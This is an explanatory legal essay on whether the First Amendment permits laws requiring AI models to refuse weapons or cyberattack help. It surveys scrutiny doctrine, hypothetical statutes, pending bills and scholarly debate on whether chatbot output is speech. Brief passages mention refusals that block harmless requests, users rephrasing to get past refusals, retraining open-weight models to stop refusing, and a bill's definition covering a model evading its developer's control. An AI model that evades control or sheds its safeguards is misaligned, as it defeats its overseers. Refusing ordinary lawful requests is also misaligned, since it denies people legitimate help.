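# Can the law require AI models to refuse dangerous technical information? The First Amendment question

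## How courts judge laws that restrict speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". Some proposed laws would require companies that develop AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to make those models withhold help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A refusal that the law requires, rather than one the company chooses, is a mandated refusal. To decide whether to uphold such a requirement, American courts would ask a series of questions that they ask about any law that affects speech. The Supreme Court developed most of those questions in cases about newspapers, parades, protests and pornography.

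Suppose a state bars chatbots from explaining how to make a dangerous virus spread more easily. A company that runs a chatbot might sue to block the law, and so might a user, such as a virologist whose ordinary questions now go unanswered. According to *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026), a paper for the advocacy group TechFreedom, the company would claim a right to editorial control over its training data and guardrails, and the user would claim a right to receive information. The user's claim has some precedent in a 1997 case, in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on indecent online messages because the ban suppressed speech that adults had a constitutional right to receive.

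Neither plaintiff has to wait for a fine before suing. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), a Supreme Court case, Colorado counsellor Kaley Chiles challenged a state ban on "conversion therapy" for minors before the state had enforced it against her. The courts let her proceed because she wanted to keep speaking to clients in ways the ban now covered, and because Colorado would not rule out enforcing it against her.

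AI developers have begun to bring such suits too. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes one by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. That law compels speech, whereas a law requiring AI models to refuse would forbid it, but the First Amendment applies to both. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case goes on, and xAI appealed.

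### Only governments can violate the First Amendment

The First Amendment applies to government acts, which lawyers call state action. These include statutes, city ordinances, public school rules and individual prosecutions. With few exceptions, it does not apply to private decisions, according to *Freedom of Speech* (2024), a Congressional Research Service guide for members of Congress. A newspaper that rejects a reader's letter does not violate anyone's constitutional rights, and neither does a company whose chatbot declines to answer a question.

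That holds even for a refusal that looks hard to defend. In *Silenced by Design*, El Touny (2026) asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarise published reports on Lavender, an Israeli military AI project. Copilot declined, citing "blocked content", while ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all complied. El Touny considered Copilot's refusal closer to censorship than to protection. That may be a fair criticism of Microsoft's judgement, but the refusal gives no user a First Amendment claim against the company.

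The First Amendment applies when the state is behind an AI model's refusal, most clearly when a statute requires it. It also applies when officials coerce a company into refusing. In 2024, the Supreme Court let the National Rifle Association pursue a claim that a state official had pressed regulated companies to stop doing business with the group because of its advocacy.

### How a model refuses

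Developers already make their models refuse some requests, and a law mandating refusals would make part of that process a legal duty. The process starts with training. As El Touny describes it, the developer shows the model sample requests with ideal replies. People or other models then rank pairs of answers to the same request, and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind of answer that ranks higher. If the ideal reply to a harmful request is a refusal, the model learns a tendency to refuse, but users can sometimes get it to answer anyway.

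Many developers therefore add classifiers, which are separate models used only for screening. One may check the question before the main model answers it, and another may check the answer as it is generated. Either can stop the exchange. Account limits instead depend on who the user is and what they have asked before. A developer can suspend a user who keeps probing, or limit a sensitive capability to customers whose identity it has checked.

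Refusals, classifiers and identity checks can all block harmless requests and let harmful ones through. One user in a small survey by El Touny asked ChatGPT about a technical control in the US government's AI Action Plan, which is a public document. The model refused on safety grounds, then answered when the user rephrased the question. Someone with a harmful request could try the same thing. A classifier can flag a biology student's homework and miss a well-disguised request for a weapon. An identity check can shut out an honest researcher who lacks the right papers and admit a dishonest one who has them. How often these errors happen affects whether a government could justify a law that relies on such tools.

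### Is it speech, and does the First Amendment protect it?

Courts vary somewhat in the order of their questions, but a judge hearing the virologist's case would probably begin by asking whether the statute regulates speech at all. This question of coverage is separate from protection, which is whether the First Amendment defeats the law once it applies. The First Amendment covers speaking, writing, video games, publishing, an editor's selection of other people's work and some conduct, such as burning a flag in protest. It does not cover every activity connected with speech. If officials close a bookshop under a general public-health law, the owner has no First Amendment defence merely because the shop sells books.

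Governments have a reason to describe a law as a regulation of conduct, but courts do not simply accept that description. Colorado maintained that its ban on conversion therapy governed "treatment". In *Chiles*, the Supreme Court held by eight votes to one that the ban regulated speech when the state applied it to a counsellor who only talked. The majority relied partly on a 1971 case in which California had charged a man with disturbing the peace for walking through a courthouse corridor in a jacket bearing an obscene slogan against the military draft.

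It is harder to decide whether the First Amendment covers a chatbot's answers, because no person composes them. The first court to consider the question said in 2025 that it was "not prepared" to hold that a language model's output is speech. Lyons (2026) reports in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that the case then settled, which left the question open.

If the court finds that speech is involved, it next asks whether that speech belongs to one of the few categories the First Amendment has never protected. The Supreme Court's *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) lists obscenity, defamation, fraud, incitement and speech integral to criminal conduct. For example, a dealer who lies about a used car's mileage cannot use free speech as a defense to a fraud charge.

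New categories of unprotected speech are very hard to establish, because a government has to show a long tradition of restricting the speech in question. Colorado tried to rely on the tradition of licensing medicine, but the justices replied, among other things, that the first state bill to license counsellors dated only from 1976. The Court has not recognized dangerous technical information as a category of its own. A government defending a law that requires AI models to refuse to provide it would have to show that the information falls within an existing category, or accept that it is protected and justify the law anyway.

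### Content and the levels of scrutiny

Governments may restrict protected speech if they have a good enough reason. How good the reason must be depends mainly on whether the law is content-based, meaning that it restricts expression because of its subject or message. A rule against bands playing songs about the war in a public park is content-based, while a limit on how loudly they may play is content-neutral. Courts are even more suspicious of a rule against songs that oppose the war, because it takes sides. Colorado's ban failed partly because it took sides in this way. It allowed a counsellor to support a client through gender transition but not to help a client who wanted to avoid it.

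A law may be content-based without naming any particular topic. Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, discusses a mother's suit against Character Technologies, whose chatbot she blamed for her son's suicide. Her lawyers framed the case as a claim about faulty product design, but Lyons thinks it was still content-based because the alleged harm came entirely from what the chatbot said. The case settled, so no court ruled on this.

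Once the court has classified the law, it picks a test. American lawyers call these tests levels of scrutiny.

| Level | When it usually applies | What the law must satisfy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | Laws on conduct, or on unprotected speech only | Some conceivable rational ground for the law | A ban on fraudulent sales talk |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Content-neutral laws and most limits on advertising | An important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and no substantially greater burden on speech than needed | A volume limit for concerts in a park |
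| Strict scrutiny | Content-based laws | Narrow tailoring to a compelling interest, by the least restrictive means | A ban on songs about the war |

Laws rarely survive strict scrutiny. Two attempts to keep children away from online pornography show how much the level of scrutiny can affect the outcome. In 2004 the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to a federal law that made it a crime to post material harmful to minors for commercial purposes. It kept the law on hold because the government had not shown that filtering software on home computers would protect children less well. Texas later required pornographic websites to check that visitors were adults. In *Free Speech Coalition* the Supreme Court held that this burdened adults' speech only incidentally and applied intermediate scrutiny. The challengers again argued that other methods would work better, but the Court upheld the law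 because intermediate scrutiny does not require a state to choose the least restrictive method.

Under both tests the government carries the burden of proof, and it must show that the harm is real, not conjectural. The Congressional Research Service notes that laws that fail usually do so because they are poorly tailored, either restricting too much speech or leaving too much of the problem untouched. It lists national security among the interests the Supreme Court has called compelling. A government defending a rule about biological weapons would therefore probably find it easier to show that its aim is important than that the rule fits the aim.

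Parties often fight hardest over which level of scrutiny applies. In the xAI case, as Sokhansanj and Arnold recount, the judge started with strict scrutiny because the law compels public disclosures. He then reasoned that the summaries of training data are commercial speech because they help people compare products, so intermediate scrutiny applied instead. He thought it was too early to tell whether the law would pass that test.

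### Permission in advance, vague terms and excessive reach

A plaintiff can also raise three further objections, each with its own rules. One is that the law imposes a prior restraint, an official order or licence requirement that stops speech before it happens. A city imposes a prior restraint if it makes a cinema submit every film to a censor before showing it, but not if it only prosecutes the cinema afterwards. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, for reasons that go back to the licensing of printers in England, but they tolerate some licensing for purposes such as health and safety.

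The distinction between prior restraint and later punishment needs care with chatbots. A filter always blocks an answer before the user sees it, but if the state only fines a company for bad answers, the state itself acts afterwards. A law requiring an agency to approve every model before its public release looks much more like a prior restraint.

A plaintiff may also argue that a law is too vague, either because ordinary people cannot tell what it prohibits or because officials can enforce it as they please. Cincinnati once made it a crime for people to gather on a sidewalk and behave in a manner "annoying" to passers-by. The Supreme Court struck down the ordinance in 1971 because people differ in what annoys them. Vagueness especially harms speech because cautious speakers avoid even lawful speech when they cannot tell what is prohibited. If a law penalized developers for "dangerous" biology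 answers without defining the term, they would have reason to block a good deal of textbook material.

A law is overbroad if it has some proper uses but also restricts too much protected speech. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on selling depictions of animal cruelty because it could apply to hunting videos as well as films of animal fights. Unusually, people can challenge a law as overbroad even when the government could lawfully punish their own speech, because the law may be frightening others into silence. The Court calls invalidating a law for overbreadth "strong medicine", and in 2023 it declined to strike down a law against encouraging illegal immigration on that ground. It read that law narrowly and found that most of its uses were legitimate.

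### Attacking the whole law or one use of it

Overbreadth is one form of facial challenge, which asks the court to strike down a whole law. In an as-applied challenge, the plaintiff objects only to the law's effect on particular speech, and the government can still enforce the law against others if the plaintiff wins. Chiles brought an as-applied challenge. She conceded that Colorado could ban physical "treatments" and contested the ban only as it governed her conversations.

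The leading case on the first kind is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). In 2021 Florida and Texas limited the power of large social media platforms to remove or demote users' posts. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Facebook and YouTube, challenged both laws on their face. One appeals court kept Florida's law on hold and another ruled for Texas, but both focused almost entirely on Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. The Supreme Court threw out both rulings because neither court had considered everything else the laws might cover.

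*Moody* explains how courts must decide a facial challenge. The court lists what the law covers and decides which of those uses are unconstitutional. The plaintiff wins only if they substantially outweigh the constitutional ones. Nobody had drawn up such a list for the Florida or Texas law. The justices wondered whether the laws applied to Gmail's filters, customer reviews on Etsy and the running of Uber, and the lawyer for Texas said he did not know whether his state's law went beyond Facebook and YouTube. But the majority added that Texas would probably lose on the main feeds, because choosing and ranking posts there is an editorial activity. Justice Thomas would abolish facial challenges because he believes federal courts may decide only the case of the parties before them.

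This makes a broad suit against a mandated refusal harder for a company than a narrow one. Its lawyers would have to weigh the students, journalists and novelists the statute silences against the would-be attackers it stops. That weighing might be simpler if the statute covered only one narrow kind of answer. Shortly after *Moody*, a federal appeals court found the weighing simple for one requirement of a California online privacy law, because it concluded that the requirement raised the same First Amendment problem every time it applied.

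The virologist, suing over a few specific questions, would have much less to prove. But a win would bind only the state. The company could still choose to refuse those questions, and the First Amendment would give the virologist no way to make it answer.

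## What a law requiring refusals would say

Whether a law requiring refusals is constitutional depends a good deal on its wording. A legislature could punish a developer for every dangerous answer its model gives, or only for carelessness. It could require developers to get permission before releasing a model, or allow a model to give dangerous help to some people but not others. Real bills tend to mix these approaches, which makes them hard to test against the First Amendment, so the four simplified, hypothetical laws below take one approach each.

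### Four model laws

All four concern "specified weapons help", which means the kinds of help with making or using a biological weapon, or with carrying out a cyberattack, that the legislature or an agency has listed.

| Model law | Text |
|---|---|
| Output ban | "A developer shall ensure that its models do not give any user specified weapons help." |
| Duty of care | "A developer shall take reasonable care to prevent its models from giving specified weapons help, and is liable for any harm that follows if it does not." |
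| Release approval | "No developer may release a model until the agency is satisfied that the model reliably refuses to give specified weapons help." |
| Access rule | "A developer may let its models give specified weapons help only to users whom it has verified or the agency has licensed." |

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he is researching a thriller and gets help that is on the list. Under the output ban, the developer has broken the law, even if it tried hard to prevent this. Under the duty of care, a court would ask whether the developer's precautions were reasonable, and if they were not, anyone the man went on to injure could sue. Under release approval, the developer has not broken the law if the agency approved the model first. Under the access rule, it matters who the man is, because a licensed vaccine researcher could have asked for the same help openly.

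The laws would also suppress different amounts of harmless speech. Training gives a model only a tendency to refuse, so no developer could guarantee compliance with the output ban. The safest course for developers would be to block anything close to the list, including many things students and journalists ask about. The duty of care would reduce the pressure to block so much, but developers may not learn what counts as reasonable until a court tells them. The access rule would restrict honest experts less, but they would have to give up their anonymity to get access.

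Release approval would have an agency check a model before anyone uses it, but it would also let the agency decide which models the public may use at all. It would be especially hard on developers that publish their model weights, the numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run a copy of a trained model. People who have the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing, so the agency might never approve its release.

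The law's reach also depends on how specific the list is. An entry for "information about dangerous pathogens" would cover most of a microbiology course, while an entry for help with one particular step in producing a weapon would affect very few people.

### What the states require

Three states have passed laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. None of them orders a model to refuse to help with weapons. They mainly require disclosure, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI. A developer must publish a safety framework describing how it evaluates and addresses catastrophic risks. When it releases a model, it must also publish the model's capabilities, limitations and safety test results. And it must report serious incidents, such as the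 theft of model weights.

The three laws also protect whistleblowers and cap a developer's total liability for incidents at between $1 million and $3 million, according to *A view from DC*, a column from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Illinois adds independent audits, which the audited company pays for. Bullock expects this arrangement to favour auditors who cause their clients the least trouble.

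California's SB 53 has been in effect since January 2026, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. The Illinois audits had not begun when Bullock wrote in July 2026. He notes that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a minimal framework that describes its precautions only in general terms. A developer can evidently satisfy the law without saying much about what its models refuse.

These laws can still turn a voluntary refusal into a legal duty. SB 53 penalizes a large developer that does not follow its own framework. If a developer promises in its framework that its models will block requests for help with biological weapons, it cannot quietly drop the block. But the developer made that promise voluntarily and can revise it, so California enforces the refusal without deciding what the model may output.

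Another California law, SB 243, requires operators of companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, to maintain a protocol for preventing the chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm. That comes close to a mandated refusal, though it doesn't cover weapons. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

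### What Congress is considering

Congress has not passed a comparable law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious bills on frontier AI: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Two other proposals deal with developers' duties and liability.

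| Proposal | Latest known status | Closest model law |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House in July 2026, since revised | None |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate in December 2026 | Release approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, December 2026 | Release approval, with some liability |
| Senate negotiators' bill | No text published as of mid-September 2026 | Duty of care, with a power to block releases |
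| CLAIM Act | Announced in October 2026 | Duty of care |

None of these is an output ban. The FRONTIER Act does, however, contain a definition that a legislature could use to write one. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a disaster. The disaster must be a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways:

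- It gives help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, and that help is not publicly available.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that the public can get in "substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). An answer is therefore not excluded just because another chatbot also gives it. The exclusion roughly limits the definition to uplift, meaning help towards causing harm that someone could not have got without the model. The bill leaves unclear whether the exclusion covers an answer whose facts are all public but have never been published together as a solution to one person's problem.

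The FRONTIER Act uses this definition to determine what developers must plan for. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an outside auditor every year. The very largest would also have to hire a licensed organization to assess whether they reduce catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Refusals are one way to reduce the risk, but the bill does not require them. Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer would have to file a statement with the government covering matters such as the developer's owners and addresses, but nobody would have to approve the model.

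The July bill goes further by letting the Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency, order a developer to suspend or restrict a model, even one that only the developer's own staff use, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong. An order to restrict a model could perhaps require it to refuse certain requests, which would amount to an output ban on a single company.

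The July bill is pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page. Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, has since produced a revised version, which Hashim and colleagues say sets no binding federal safety standards and leaves stronger state laws in place. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who led the original bill with her, has not formally joined her on the revision.

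The MONITOR Act comes closest to release approval. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced it on December 3, 2026, according to his news release, carried by Targeted News Service. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organizations would test the models. An agency running this system would probably consider more than refusals. The model law covers only refusals because requiring them raises the free speech problem most directly.

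The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. An outline released two weeks before the draft also included civil penalties. In a press release from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law. One of its three sponsors, Celeste Maloy of Utah, is a Republican. If Congress passed the act, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, but the power to issue emergency orders would begin almost at once.

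The draft also makes developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This fits a model that breaks into a hospital's computers without being asked. It fits less well when a user gets a model's help with a weapon and then attacks someone, because the attack is the user's own act. The duty of care would apply to both cases, as long as the help was on the list.

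Senate negotiators have discussed a requirement closer to that duty. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on talks between Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. In September the negotiators were still discussing how much power the government should have. In October Trahan announced the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

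None of these proposals closely matches the access rule. An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan came nearest. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a summary of that draft by the law firm McGuireWoods, describes a duty to give people who maintain critical open-source software controlled access to frontier models so that they can make the software more secure. That provision does not restrict anyone else's access. In June 2026, a government export order did bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, but it covered the whole model, not just dangerous help.

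### New York's law for 3D printers

The closest enacted law on dangerous technical material covers 3D printers rather than AI models. New York adopted it in May 2026, and it could require the printers to come with technology that stops them from making guns. *‘It’s not going to work’* (Lieb, 2026), an Associated Press report, calls the law the first of its kind. California's legislature is considering a similar bill.

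Legislators are worried about "ghost guns", homemade firearms without serial numbers, which police find hard to trace. For 2023, police told the federal government of nearly 27,500 privately made guns recovered in crimes, compared with about 1,600 for 2017. The federal report with these figures does not count 3D-printed guns separately. Eleven states already generally prohibit 3D-printed guns, and six more require serial numbers on them. New Jersey bans distributing gun files to most people. New York's law instead requires the restriction to be built into the printer.

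A panel of experts will first draw up standards for software that can recognize gun designs. The software would compare every design sent to the printer with a digital library of firearm parts, perhaps by shape and dimensions, and reject anything too similar. Solomon Diamond, an engineering professor at Dartmouth College, likens the idea to a phone app that identifies a tree or flower from a photograph. An employee of Physna, a company that sells such technology, told Lieb that it is ready. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders against known dangerous sequences in much the same way.

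The panel can start work now, but the requirement to install the software will not begin until 2029, or later if the panel decides that the technology is not yet feasible. New York has therefore required refusals without knowing whether printers can carry them out reliably.

The Association of 3D Printing backs the law, but its executive chairman, Bill Decker, told Lieb that "it's not going to work" and called it mostly a political statement. He expects criminals to alter their designs or print them elsewhere.

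Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worries about the opposite error, that more aggressive software will reject a larger number of harmless objects. A pipe can look like part of a gun, and an S-shaped wall hook can look like a part that turns a semiautomatic weapon into a machine gun. Mir calls such systems "censorship algorithms" that block lawful speech. Mir adds that if the software sends designs to a remote AI system for checking, it could also expose people's artistic or commercial work.

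The National Rifle Association objects on gun-rights grounds, saying that homemade firearms are an American tradition and that measures like this restrict only people who obey the law. Everytown for Gun Safety, which campaigns for tighter gun laws, replies that people who cannot legally buy guns, such as children and convicted felons, can get them through 3D printing.

The printer software would work much like a classifier that checks a question before a chatbot answers it, and Decker and Mir's complaints apply to both. But New York's law, as Lieb describes it, requires printers to have the software, while the output ban would hold a developer responsible for every failure, even if it had installed the best filter available.

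A chatbot's refusal also differs from a printer's because it withholds the information itself. When a printer refuses a design, it doesn't make the object, but the user keeps the file and can read, study or share it. A court could therefore uphold New York's printer law as a safety rule for a machine without deciding whether a state may require a chatbot to refuse questions.

### Four sample outputs

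A model can help with a weapon in very different ways, and a law requiring refusals might be constitutional for some but not others. Four sample outputs cover the range.

One example is a textbook explanation of how a pathogen causes disease. A student asks why an infection is dangerous, and the model describes how the microbe enters the body and damages tissue, and how the immune system responds. Any university library holds the same information, so the answer gives a would-be attacker almost no additional help. The FRONTIER Act's definition would exclude it. It would count as specified weapons help only if someone wrote the list carelessly, but a nervous developer might block it anyway.

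Another is tailored troubleshooting for someone making a weapon. The user describes a step that went wrong, and the model works out the likely cause and suggests a correction. The user may then report the result and ask again. Each fact in the reply may appear in some published paper, but the user did not know which paper to look for or how to apply it. The model supplies that judgement, as an experienced colleague would. Since the user can hide the purpose of the question, the model may be unable to tell this person from a scientist with a similar problem and a good reason to solve it.

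In the third sample, a user asks for software that exploits a weakness in a certain kind of computer system, and the model writes a working attack program. A programmer can learn from the code, and a security team can use it to test its own company's defences, but a criminal can also run it without understanding it. The program doesn't affect anyone's computer until a person decides to run it.

The last is an agent that carries out the intrusion itself. An agent is a model connected to tools that let it act, for example by running commands on a computer. The user names a target, and the agent looks for a weakness, breaks in and copies the files. The user may never read anything it writes. The FRONTIER Act treats a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight separately from help with a weapon, although a break-in at one dentist's office would fall far short of its $1 billion threshold.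 A law against the agent's intrusion resembles an ordinary burglary law much more than a law against the textbook explanation does. Yet the agent breaks in by generating text, which other software runs as commands.

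## Whether a model's answers count as speech

Speech normally has a speaker, but it is not obvious who the speaker is when a chatbot answers a question. The company that built the model never saw the answer, the user did not write it, and the model is a computer program. Several legal scholars conclude that nobody is speaking, so governments may regulate a model's answers much as they regulate other products. Their critics think this overlooks the people who build chatbots and, above all, the people who read what chatbots write. If courts decided that nobody is speaking, a law requiring refusals would face a much easier First Amendment test, or none at all.

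### The argument that nobody is speaking

The argument has five premises:

1. The First Amendment fully protects speech only when someone with First Amendment rights is speaking.
2. A model has no such rights.
3. The developer does not know or intend the particular answer, so the answer is not the developer's speech.
4. The user asked for the answer but did not compose it, so it is not the user's speech either.
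5. A corporation has speech rights only because the people in it do, so it cannot claim an answer that none of them could claim.

If all five hold, no rights-holder speaks when a model answers a question.

Almost everyone accepts that a model has no rights of its own. Salib, in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), points out that the Constitution generally covers only American citizens and people within the United States, which leaves out most human beings. A professor in Belgium, for example, has no First Amendment right to contribute to American debates, even if she has much to add. Animals have no First Amendment rights either, and in 1983 a federal appeals court refused to hear a free speech claim on behalf of a talking cat. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson, in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), think the First Amendment probably does protect chatbot answers, but they agree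 that the rights belong to people.

The scholars who think nobody is speaking when a model answers disagree about what is missing. Salib thinks it is a speaker with rights. He is willing to treat a model's answers as speech, perhaps even as the model's own, just as a Belgian's lecture in Belgium is speech even though the lecturer has no First Amendment rights. His argument therefore does not depend on whether a model understands anything.

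Austin and Levy (2025) argue in *Speech Certainty* that words are speech only if the speaker knows what they are at the moment of speaking, and that this knowledge is missing when a model answers. They illustrate this with imaginary social networks. One programmer hates vegetables and writes a rule that blocks any post containing the word "eggplant". She never reads the posts, but she knows her site will exclude that word, so the resulting feed is her speech. Another wants only pictures of plums and writes a rule that publishes any photo that is at least 70% purple. Some eggplants will get through, but the feed is still her speech because the computer follows her rule exactly.

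Austin and Levy argue that machine learning is different because no person writes the rule. The programmer supplies examples, and a mathematical procedure adjusts the model until it handles them well. They conclude that nobody can claim the output as speech, since its content can't be known with certainty in advance. Dylan Moses replies in the Berkman Klein Center's *Why I'm Uncertain About 'Speech Certainty'* (2026) that a simpler reason to deny protection is that the output is not human. He adds that the Supreme Court has never protected nonhuman speech "absent some connection to a user or receiver". That qualification matters a good deal because a chatbot's answer nearly always has a receiver.

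*Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) argues that a model's answers are not speech because the model does not intend to communicate. A black armband is speech when someone wears it to protest a war, but scraps of black cloth on a factory floor are not. The paper likens a model's answers to the scraps, on the grounds that intention requires sentience and self-awareness, which it says models lack. It also lists things that models of GPT-4's generation did badly, such as innovating and solving unfamiliar problems. Newer models do both far better, so the argument now has to rest on models' lack of intention rather than their lack of ability.

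These positions would leave governments with different amounts of freedom to restrict a model's answers. If Austin and Levy are right, the First Amendment does not protect those answers at all. Salib would still give some weight to people's interest in reading them. Atkinson and colleagues would have courts apply a weak form of intermediate scrutiny, because restricting a model's answers may affect what people go on to say.

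### Whether the developer speaks through its model

Salib contrasts chatbots with *Papers, Please*, a video game in which the player checks passports for a totalitarian state. The First Amendment covers video games, and this one conveys its designer's view of how ordinary people come to serve evil. The designer had to work to keep the game on that message. Chatbot developers instead try to build a system that can say almost anything. ChatGPT can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, for example, though OpenAI's engineers presumably have no views on the subject to convey.

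In Salib's view, training does not change this, because it instils general values rather than particular messages. He compares it to raising a child. If a mother teaches her daughter to be kind, and the daughter then says that she loves Aunt Jennifer, nobody would conclude that the mother loves Aunt Jennifer. Developers also often disown their models' output. Atkinson and colleagues note that Google tells users that Gemini's suggestions do not represent Google's views.

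Volokh and colleagues see a larger role for the developer in a model's answers. A newspaper's owner shapes its articles by hiring the reporters and setting policies, even without writing the articles. A developer similarly shapes a model's answers by choosing the training data, rating sample answers and adjusting the model accordingly. Some developers also train their models to follow written principles for how to respond, as Anthropic has done with its "constitution". Such principles are something close to an editorial policy.

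*Moody* gives this comparison some support because it treated choosing and ranking posts on platforms' main feeds as editorial, even though software does most of that sorting. But the majority did not address feeds that respond only to what users seem to want. Justice Barrett wondered whether a platform makes an expressive choice if it tells an AI system to remove "hateful" posts and lets the system decide what is hateful, and a chatbot's developer leaves at least as much to the software.

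A developer might also cite *303 Creative v. Elenis*, a 2023 case about a Colorado web designer who did not want to make wedding websites for same-sex couples. The Supreme Court held that the state could not force her to, because the websites would be her speech even though she would make them for clients. But the designer would have composed each site herself, whereas no one at a chatbot company composes the answers. Salib imagines the designer's parents suing because they had taught her the beliefs at stake. They would lose, and he thinks a developer is in much the same position.

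Volokh and colleagues concede that it may be hard to decide whether developers have First Amendment rights in their models' answers. They see a risk that the argument for such rights would reach too far, since hiring and budget decisions also affect what a company says, and the First Amendment presumably does not protect all of those.

A law requiring refusals would put developers in a particularly awkward position, because they already train their models to withhold help with weapons. To claim such help as its own speech, a company would have to argue that it meant the model to give it, and that argument could damage the company if someone later used the help to hurt people. The company would do better to argue that it wants its model to give a harmless answer that the law also blocks, such as an explanation for a vaccine researcher.

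### Whether the law would compel a design

The developer could instead argue that the law compels it to build a product with the state's values in place of its own. Training a model to refuse means judging some answers better than others, which arguably expresses a view about what a model ought to say.

Salib accepts that rating an answer might be expressive, but he thinks it is more like a factory worker rejecting a faulty brake part. He warns that if every such step counted as speech, companies could challenge a great many ordinary laws under the First Amendment.

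A First Amendment challenge would depend largely on how closely the law controlled the model's design. The output ban and the duty of care do not tell a developer how to make a model refuse, so the developer could leave the training alone and add a filter. Neither law requires the developer to give or endorse a reason for refusing. Release approval would be easier to attack if the agency began telling developers which principles to train into their models.

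A law that dictated the wording of the refusal would raise a separate problem. Even under Austin and Levy's strict test, a fixed message written by an employee is speech, because the employee knows exactly what it says. A state could therefore be free to forbid the model's answer but still have trouble forcing the company to replace it with a government warning.

### Whether the user speaks with the model

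Salib thinks a user is talking with the model, not through it. Suppose Amber asks her friend Betty for a haiku about fettuccine alfredo, and Betty's poem mentions cream, which the traditional recipe does not contain. The mistake is Betty's, not Amber's, because Betty wrote the poem. Salib says the same reasoning applies if Amber asks ChatGPT instead. The US Copyright Office has used almost identical reasoning in deciding whether users can copyright what AI systems generate for them.

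Salib allows a few exceptions to his claim that a model's outputs are not protected speech, such as when a user asks a model to repeat her own words. He also accepts that a user who later recites a model's poem in the street makes it her own speech. But a mandated refusal would stop the model from producing an answer without stopping anyone from publishing one.

Volokh and colleagues reply that the First Amendment also protects the use of tools for creating speech. Several federal appeals courts have recognized a right to film police officers in public. Filming gives people something to publish, even though it is not yet speaking. A journalist who asks a chatbot to summarize research for an article is also gathering material for her own speech.

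Atkinson and colleagues find the comparison between a chatbot and a camera weak because a camera records what its owner points it at, whereas a chatbot's user cannot foresee the answer. They add that nobody has a right to the best possible tool. The First Amendment does not entitle a sculptor to a machine gun, for example, even if firing one at a block of marble might get striking results. Salib accepts that a model can be a tool for speech, but he compares it to a loudspeaker, which the government can regulate more freely than the speech that comes out of it.

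The tool argument would help a novelist researching a plot or a security expert drafting a report, but it would do little for someone who wants to fix a failed step in making a weapon and has no plans to say anything about it. A narrow law would still leave the model available for nearly every kind of writing.

### Whether the user has a right to read the answer

Volokh and colleagues put most weight on users as readers. Their argument does not need the model or its developer to have any rights, because people can benefit from reading something whoever or whatever produced it. They point to Supreme Court decisions that rest at least partly on the interests of the audience:

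- In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the post office held back "communist political propaganda" from abroad unless the addressee asked for it in writing. The Court struck down the law because it violated the addressee's rights, although the senders could include foreign governments.
- In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Court held that a state could not punish a man for having obscene films in his own home. It said that the Constitution protects a right to receive information and ideas.
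- In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), American professors wanted to hear a Belgian Marxist, Ernest Mandel, whom the government would not let into the country. The Court acknowledged that their own First Amendment interests were at stake, but the government won.

Volokh and colleagues add that Americans have a protected interest in reading Aristotle, even though he is dead and has no constitutional rights. This example gives their argument only limited support, because a living publisher, who does have rights, usually prints and sells the book. *Lamont* is better evidence because the mail could come directly from a foreign state.

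They also imagine a state that bans chatbots from criticizing the government or discussing abortion. If chatbot answers are not speech, it is hard to see how the First Amendment would stop such a ban. This is probably the strongest reason for courts to hesitate before accepting Austin and Levy's view, which is not limited to dangerous subjects.

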